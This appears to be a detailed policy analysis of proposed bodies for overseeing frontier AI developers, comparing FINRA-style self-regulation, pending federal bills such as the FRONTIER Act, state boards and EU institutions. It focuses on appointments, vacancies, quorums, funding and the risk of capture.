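A rule that FINRA proposes counts as approved if the SEC misses the deadline for deciding on it. If Congress copied this clause for AI, an industry body could loosen its own tests whenever the agency overseeing it was too short of members or too slow to decide in time. Congress could limit automatic approval to rules that tighten tests.

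### The Hassabis and White House plans

Demis Hassabis published his plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. According to Claims Journal, a board of independent technical experts would review models, the industry would fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved effective, they would have to take part to sell in the United States. The body could also slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

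Three days later Bloomberg reported on the White House's own plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan would have created an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. Officials had not settled who would pay for the regulator, what it would test, or what the SEC would do, and the President had not yet reviewed the plan.

A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization circulated within the administration that summer and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-August the President called Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach but did not ask him to drop the idea (The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026)). Appointments matter because a friendly board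 could make a strict charter harmless. By September, Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, described a version that reported to a Treasury official instead of the SEC, which would have removed even the need for commissioners to vote.

The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did more, according to Li (2026), writing for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. The three companies now plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with no government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for pre-release testing, incident reporting and auditor certification, but that nobody has said how it would enforce them. Its organizers have discussed possible leaders from both parties,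 including Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though Li notes that they had not approached everyone on the list. The organizers do not expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models in the first round.

The administration meanwhile chose voluntary commitments. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the administration and the companies set deadlines for the nonbinding accord on 3 December. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Neither Hassabis's plan nor the White House's has become a law or an executive order.

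Critics say promises are not enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and its allies told Senate leaders in September that the government should set binding standards and require independent audits.

### Money, access and drift

Nguyen and colleagues would accept something like FINRA if its designers split it into three parts. The body that defines "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies, so a company could not use funding to weaken the definition of safety. The companies would pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use, though a company could still cut the toolmakers' funding. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organization RAND, would run the evaluations.

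Evaluators' access to models needs the same protection as their funding. Developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want multiyear agreements that tie funding to access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either one.

Nguyen and colleagues would also make evaluation a stable career with its own conflict rules, so that fewer people use it as a step toward a job at an AI company. A charter could limit public governors' drift toward the industry by requiring each of them to disclose their finances every year and by counting anyone who had acquired an interest in a developer as an industry governor. The board would then have to refill the public seat or lose its lawful majority.

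The source of neutral funding is less clear. Congress and the President could cut off annual appropriations. The fee paid to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes American accounting rules, is a better model. The law requires public companies to pay it, so a company that dislikes a standard cannot stop paying.

Gadinis recommends the international version of that board. The accounting profession founded its predecessor in 1973 and ran it as a club until the SEC refused to recognize its rules. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

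A veto over members is a modest power, but a determined government can influence a board in other ways. In October 2008 the international board hurriedly relaxed a rule on valuing financial assets after pressure from the European Union. The American board relaxed its own rule the following April, three weeks after members of a House subcommittee berated its chairman. Independent appointments did not protect either board from legislators who could threaten to write the rules themselves. Accounting standards also bind companies only because governments require them, so Gadinis's design would still need a law or a regulator to make it binding.

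### The law on private power

American courts have long distrusted laws that let private parties regulate their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government agency approved them. The rule since then has been that a private body may help an agency but must stay subordinate to it.

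*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) applied the rule to the model that Hassabis wants to copy. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of violating an earlier order thousands of times and started a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. Expulsion would have taken effect, and put Alpine out of business, before the SEC reviewed it. A divided panel of the D.C. Circuit held that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

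Under the same reasoning, a private AI standards body probably could not ban a model on its own authority. A government official who answers to the President would have to be able to review the ban before it took effect. Private bodies are therefore poorly suited to holding emergency powers, since review takes time and the official can refuse to approve the ban.

The Supreme Court was more accepting of private help in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company manages the fund that subsidizes phone and internet service in poor and rural areas, and projects how much money the fund will need. The justices upheld this arrangement six to three because the FCC makes the decisions and the company only advises. A private AI tester that sent its results to an agency would be in a similar position, which supports Freedman's division of labor.

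Courts have not settled whether private bodies can enforce federal law. In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to regulate doping and safety in horse racing, with five independent directors and four from the industry. After an appeals court found that the FTC had too little control over the authority, Congress let the FTC rewrite its rules. Appeals courts then disagreed on whether the authority could investigate and punish people itself, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration. An AI body that only proposed standards would face less legal risk.

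A body that Congress calls private may still legally be part of the government. Congress described the board that oversees auditors as a nonprofit corporation outside the government, but in *Free Enterprise Fund* both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the Supreme Court had held that a corporation is part of the government, at least for purposes of constitutional rights, if Congress created it for public ends and the government has permanent power to appoint most of its directors. If the President or an agency appoints a majority of an AI standards board, drafters should expect courts to treat its leaders as officers whom the President must be able to control.

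Since *Free Enterprise Fund*, the SEC has been able to dismiss members of the auditors' board at will. It removed the board's chair in June 2021, and the next chair resigned at the SEC chairman's request in July 2025. Both left within six months of a new President taking office.

The Standards Authority that the three companies plan would avoid these problems because it would have no legal power over anyone, but it would raise antitrust risks. If competitors agreed to delay their models, a rival or a customer could sue them for restricting trade. Much of the protection that FINRA's members have from such suits comes from government supervision. The companies could reduce the risk by publishing standards that each developer adopts separately.

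### Independent verification organizations

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would license IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new models. Expert panels could advise on issuing and revoking licenses.

| Ground for losing a license | Whom it mainly guards against |
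|---|---|
| The plan is materially misleading, or the IVO departs from it | Dishonest or careless testers |
| A change compromises its independence from the industry | Captured testers |
| Models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe | Lenient testers |
| Its methods have become obsolete | Complacent testers |

An IVO could keep its license after a model failed if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its recommendations. This exception is sensible because it rewards testers for reporting problems in writing.

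But all the grounds depend on the official's judgment. An official who wanted to please the industry could leave a lenient IVO alone and call a strict one's methods obsolete. The grounds also cover only independence from the AI industry, so an IVO that softened its findings to please the White House would not clearly violate them. A drafter could add political interference as a ground for revocation, require the official to publish reasons for every revocation, and let an IVO keep working while it appeals to a court. Licenses should also stay valid while the official's post is vacant, or the vacancy could halt every assessment.

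The harder question is who chooses the tester. The July bill also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. A developer could pay the auditor, and neither could hold a financial interest in the other, but the auditor would still want to be hired again. Freedman expects competition to favor the IVOs best at finding risks, though he acknowledges that competition can be abused. If developers choose the IVO, competition may favor those that find fewer risks.

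The usual remedy is to let the licensing body assign testers and pay them from a pool of developers' fees. In 2010 the Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings, but the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced it with a study, and the SEC never adopted the system. Drafters should expect the industry to resist this clause more than any other.

States have started to act on their own. Freedman reports that Connecticut and Virginia have passed bills establishing independent verification. The most important part of either bill is the legal effect it gives a verifier's approval. If developers have no duty to use a verifier and gain nothing in court from doing so, few will pay for one.

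Other states have disagreed about whether to require outside checks. Illinois S.B. 315 requires them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Legislators in California and New York removed a similar requirement from drafts of their frontier AI laws, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

### State boards with several appointers

The President cannot dismiss state officials. States can also divide appointments in ways that Congress cannot, because the federal Appointments Clause does not apply to state governments.

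The California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes rules on automated decisions about consumers, has a board of five. The governor appoints the chair and one other member. The attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, for up to eight years, and the same appointer fills any vacancy. No single appointer can empty more than two seats, and the other three members are still a majority of the board.

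Suppose that an outsider has a 20% chance of winning over each of the four appointers, independently of the others, and that each appointer then controls its own seats. The outsider gets a majority by winning over the governor and at least one other appointer, or all three of the others without the governor. The chance of this is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8³) + 0.8 × 0.2³, or 10.4%. That is about half the risk with a single appointer and the same as the risk with three separate appointers, because the governor's second seat cancels the benefit of a fourth appointer.

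The calculation makes California look better than it should, because Democrats have held all four appointing offices since the agency opened. In April 2025 Governor Newsom urged the board to narrow its draft rules on automated decisions, and it did so in May. Business groups had lobbied for the same changes, so it is unclear how much the two seats he fills mattered.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The governor appoints the department's single head, the superintendent, with the state senate's consent. When the superintendent left in October 2025, Governor Hochul immediately named an acting one. Because the department has a single head, the office needs no quorum, but a governor who disliked its work would have to replace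 only one official.

States can also act together. In 1980 Congress let Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington form a council to plan the region's electricity supply and protect its fish. Each governor appoints two of the eight members, and the council's plan guides the federal agency that sells the region's hydropower. To adopt the plan, the council needs either six votes or a majority that includes at least one member from every state. A federal appeals court upheld the council in 1986 because its members are state officials. A similar council could set AI testing standards, although today's Supreme Court might be less willing to let state appointees direct a federal agency.

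The federal government can constrain state bodies in other ways. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue over state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal funds. Congress can also override state law, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main AI bills now before Congress would preempt stronger state laws. A state that fills its board with industry experts also takes on antitrust risk. In a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board, the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by people working in the industry it regulates can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it.

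### The European Union's bodies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act let the Commission start fining developers of these models in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, not an independent agency, so its formal decisions rest on the authority of the 27 commissioners.

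The European Commission decides by a majority of all its seats, so a decision takes 14 votes even when some seats are empty. The Commission's president can require any commissioner to resign but cannot pick the successor alone. The Council, where national governments meet, appoints a successor of the same nationality by agreement with the president, after consulting the European Parliament. Only a unanimous Council can leave a commissioner's seat empty, whereas an American President can leave a commission seat empty without anyone else's agreement.

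The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each member state and advises the Commission. Each government names its own representative for three years, renewable once, so a delay by one government leaves only one of the 27 seats empty. The AI Office attends without a vote. Two-thirds of the representatives must approve the board's rules of procedure, which set how it votes on everything else.

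| Body | Who fills an empty seat | How many must agree |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | The board appoints public governors; firms elect most industry ones | A majority at a meeting with half of the public governors present |
| California privacy agency | Whoever appointed the last member | Three members for a majority of the board |
| New York's AI office | The governor, with the senate's consent, for the superintendent above it | One official |
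| European Commission | The Council, with the Commission's president | 14 of 27 |
| European AI Board | The member state concerned | Two-thirds for its own rules, which set the other majorities |

The AI Act also contains a version of Freedman's split. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, and the Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model. But the Commission chooses the scientists, and the Act does not oblige it to act on an alert.

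## Judging the federal AI bodies now proposed

Most of the AI bills before Congress would put one official in charge of an office inside an existing department. Party balance and quorum rules are irrelevant to an office with a single head, so the clauses to check are those on who appoints the official and what happens when the post is empty.

None of these bills is law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in chambers that Democrats control.

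### Offices with one head

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July House text creates its main regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in one line of the definitions section. The Commerce Secretary would choose this official, and the line sets no term, qualifications or deadline for the appointment. The Senate would have no vote, although it confirms the department's other under secretaries.

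The Under Secretary would write the rules for developers' safety plans, license the private assessors (IVOs) and receive reports of accidents. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only above set levels of revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds by rule but may not set them below the statutory levels. A captured official could therefore release a company from its duties by raising a threshold, but even a strict one could not extend the law to a smaller developer whose model turned out to be dangerous.

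Because a department head makes the appointment, the Under Secretary must be an inferior officer, and under *Arthrex* a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the Under Secretary's decisions. The clauses on rules and licenses do not mention review by the Secretary. A court would probably infer that power, since the Secretary runs the department, but adding a sentence that grants it would spare the office a lawsuit.

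The Secretary keeps the emergency power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model, even one its developer uses only internally, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under these terms, Anthropic would have had much less reason to complain in June. But no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so the safeguard fails if the Secretary is unwilling to use it.

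Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The new version puts an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm, which would give senators a say over who writes the rules. The Vacancies Act would limit how long an acting official could hold the post.

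Senate confirmation also makes it harder to open the office. Confirmations now take about six months or longer, so the post would probably be empty while the staff wrote the first rules. The Vacancies Act covers jobs whose holder has left, so the President might have no lawful way to name an acting assistant secretary to a new post that no one has held. When Congress created the CFPB, it let the Treasury Secretary use some of the bureau's powers until a director arrived, and the new bill needs a similar clause.

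The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft gave most of the same work to the director of CAISI. It required the Secretary to establish the center within 60 days and appoint a director within three months after that, so the post could lawfully stay empty for about five months. It also authorized $100 million a year for three years. The July bill dropped the center, the deadline and the funding.

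The July bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protection. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that an AI company's employee could still report an accident through the bill's confidential channel, but could lose their job for it. That omission matters more in an agency with one head, because there is no dissenting commissioner to raise the alarm.

Obernolte also sponsors H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's bill on CAISI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would write CAISI into law for five years, with $20 million a year, twice its present budget. The Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director within three months. The bill doesn't protect the director from dismissal. It is the one bill in which Congress might still have been able to do so, because the director would have no power to regulate, though the center's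 place inside a department weakens the case.

H.R. 9363 would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would write into law the sort of White House channel that worried critics in November. Congress would get a yearly report on the center's budget, staffing and general trends, and the director would decide whether to publish any evaluation. The bill also bars every level of government from using information that developers give the center to regulate them. If Congress passed both of Obernolte's bills, the center could learn from a developer's files that a model was dangerous, but the Under Secretary could not use that information to regulate the company.

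Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead put testing in the Energy Department, which already runs the national laboratories, with their classified computers and nuclear weapons scientists. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up the program. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before releasing a model or pay at least $1 million a day, but a bad result would not by itself block a release. The Energy Secretary's post is rarely vacant for long, but the secretary also looks after the nuclear arsenal.

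Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. The bill would combine safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties with emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so this is a good time to ask them who would hold the emergency authority and who would use it if that person left.

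Two other proposals raise the same question. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that members of Congress introduced an American AI Security Act with mandatory requirements on 18 September. Dario Amodei's November outline, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", includes a government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A vacant office could not use the blocking power, but a waiting period fixed in statute would still bind developers.

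### Proposals for a commission

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called in June 2026 for an AI agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or FERC. Two Senate bills from 2023, Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act and Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham's Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, proposed commissions for online platforms, but Congress passed neither. Each commission would have had five members confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Warren and Graham commission would also have licensed the largest platforms.

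The NRC's statute, from 1974, shows what an AI commission on this pattern would inherit. FERC's is nearly identical on these points.

| Clause | Wording or rule | After *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | "composed of five members" | Stands |
| Party cap | "not more than three members" from one party | Stands, but a President can leave the other seats empty |
| Quorum | "at least three members present" | Stands |
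| Term | Five years, staggered | Stands, but no longer guarantees five years in office |
| Removal | "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" | Almost certainly invalid as a limit on the President |

The ruling would have the same effect on any removal protection in the two platform bills, because both commissions would write and enforce binding rules.

The two models differ on holdovers. FERC's members may stay for some months after their terms end, but the NRC's must leave at once. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one NRC member, and another's term ended about two weeks later. That left three members, the minimum for a quorum, until the Senate confirmed the member whose term had ended for a new one in late July. Khanna's agency would do better with FERC's rule or the CPSC's.

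Critics replied that such an agency would stifle the field. The NRC's history offers them some support, since it approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. But utilities had largely stopped applying, because reactors ran far over budget, demand for electricity grew slowly and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island frightened the public. The NRC's record therefore doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, was due to its rules.

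Khanna's critics object to requiring approval before release, and they would also object if a single administrator held that power. They might accept an agency that treated models the way FERC treats rate changes, which take effect unless it acts, rather than the way it treats pipelines, which need its approval. But that agency would let models through whenever it lacked a quorum. If approval is required, a commission adds the risk that losing its quorum would stop all approvals at once.

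### The proposals compared

The President, or an official he can dismiss, could probably remove every leader in this table at will. Only the body in the last row has a party cap or a quorum.

| Proposal | Head, and who appoints | Senate consent | Rule for filling the post | If the body does nothing | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Under Secretary, by the Commerce Secretary | No | None | Models go on sale, and outside assessments never begin | Fees, for the register of developers only |
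| FRONTIER Act, November | Assistant secretary, by the President | Yes | Vacancies Act, with doubt about the first holder | Bill text to come | Bill text to come |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI director, by the Commerce Secretary | No | First director due in about five months | Models go on sale | $100 million a year authorized |
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI director, by the Commerce Secretary | No | First director due in three months | Models go on sale untested | $20 million a year authorized |
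| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Secretary, by the President | Yes | Vacancies Act | Models go on sale if their developers take part | Energy Department's budget |
| Commission like the NRC or FERC | Five members, by the President; at most three from one party; quorum of three | Yes | Holdovers at FERC, none at the NRC | Models wait, if the law requires approval | Fees that offset yearly appropriations |

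None of the first five offices has its own guaranteed funding. An authorization only permits Congress to spend, and Congress still has to appropriate the money each year. The July FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee that covers only the cost of registering them. The Under Secretary would have to pay for writing rules and licensing assessors with whatever money the Commerce Department could spare.

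### Why sponsors prefer an office

The preference for placing AI oversight in executive departments began before *Slaughter*. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office and an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal called for an independent body to license advanced AI in their 2023 framework, but their 2025 bill would give testing to the Energy Department.

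Sponsors probably had practical reasons for proposing an office inside a department instead of a new commission. A department already has lawyers, payroll and secure buildings, while a new commission has to acquire them. Republicans who oppose new agencies can more easily vote for an office. Several commissions also lost their quorums in 2025, which made the commission design look fragile. *Slaughter* then removed the strongest argument for commissions, that their members could resist a President.

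An office run by one person can still issue rules when Congress and the President disagree, because it doesn't have to wait for the Senate to fill three seats. That person's superior answers to Congress for the rules. A new law could take effect in 2027 even if the two sides could not agree on any commissioners.

The Senate would lose the most under the July bill, because senators could not block an unsuitable Under Secretary or hold up a confirmation to get answers about policy. Developers would lose the stability of staggered terms, and the public would lose a minority member who might publish what the majority left out. The office would also be part of the Commerce Department, which runs a program to promote American AI exports. The Secretary who appoints the regulator would therefore also have to help the regulated companies sell abroad, and a tester's bad report about an American model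 would complicate that work.

Senate confirmation, as in Trahan's revision, would recover part of the first loss. It would do nothing about the Secretary's conflicting duties, because an assistant secretary takes the Secretary's orders. Congress could require the head of the office to send each proposed rule to its committees on the day it goes to the Secretary, so members could see what the Secretary changed.

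### A vacancy in the first 180 days

Suppose the July FRONTIER Act had become law on 1 February 2027. Its first rules would be due on 31 July. The Secretary appoints an Under Secretary in March. In May the Under Secretary proposes the rules, a step federal law requires before they can become final, and asks for public comments. In June the Under Secretary leaves for a job in industry. The staff receive the comments and finish the drafts, but the Secretary does not appoint a successor until November.

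| Duty | Due | With the post empty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards for safety plans | 31 July 2027 | No standards, but developers must still publish plans by February 2028 that cover a list in the statute |
| Rules for licensing IVOs | 31 July 2027 | No licenses, so no outside assessments |
| Test for when a change to a model needs a new report | 31 July 2027 | Developers decide for themselves |
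| Confidential channel for accident reports | 31 July 2027 | Developers owe a report within 72 hours but have nowhere to send it |
| Channel for reports on models used internally | 31 July 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries do not arrive |
| Register of large developers | 1 February 2028 | Developers may not operate without filing, but have no form to file |
| Emergency suspension of a model | Any time | The Commerce Secretary can still act |

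Some duties survive because the statute places them directly on developers, and no official has to act first. Developers must publish a report with each new model, hire an outside auditor every year, and tell the police within 24 hours about an accident that threatens lives.

IVO assessments are the most exposed to a vacancy in the Under Secretary's post. A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, so each month of delay in licensing postpones the duty by a month. If nobody ever licenses one, the duty never begins, which gives the largest developers a reason to hope the post stays empty.

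A vacancy could have the opposite effect on the register. From February 2028 a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing and a paid fee, and the Under Secretary sets both the form and the fee. If the post were empty in the months before that date and no one had designed the form, the law could bar every large developer from running its models, with a penalty of $10,000 a day. The Attorney General would be very unlikely to sue over this, but a statute should not depend on that.

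State enforcement could stall too. A state attorney general may sue a developer under the act's reporting rules only after opting in, and the opt-in follows regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. An Under Secretary could therefore keep the states out by not writing them.

Most of this would last only as long as the Secretary allowed. The post needs no Senate vote, so the Secretary could fill it immediately or name an acting official with no time limit. A developer might challenge a rule signed by an acting official, since the bill does not provide for one. A Secretary who disliked the law could also leave the post empty for years, and anyone who wanted the rules would have to sue to enforce the missed deadlines.

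A few additions would remove most of these faults. The bill could give the Secretary 30 days to appoint the first Under Secretary, name a deputy to act in any vacancy, and require the Secretary to issue any rule not issued by its due date. It could start the assessments on a fixed date and let a developer use its yearly auditor until licensed assessors exist. A letter to the department could count as registration or as a state's decision to opt in. Accident reports could go to an existing agency, such as the federal cybersecurity agency, until the new channel opens.
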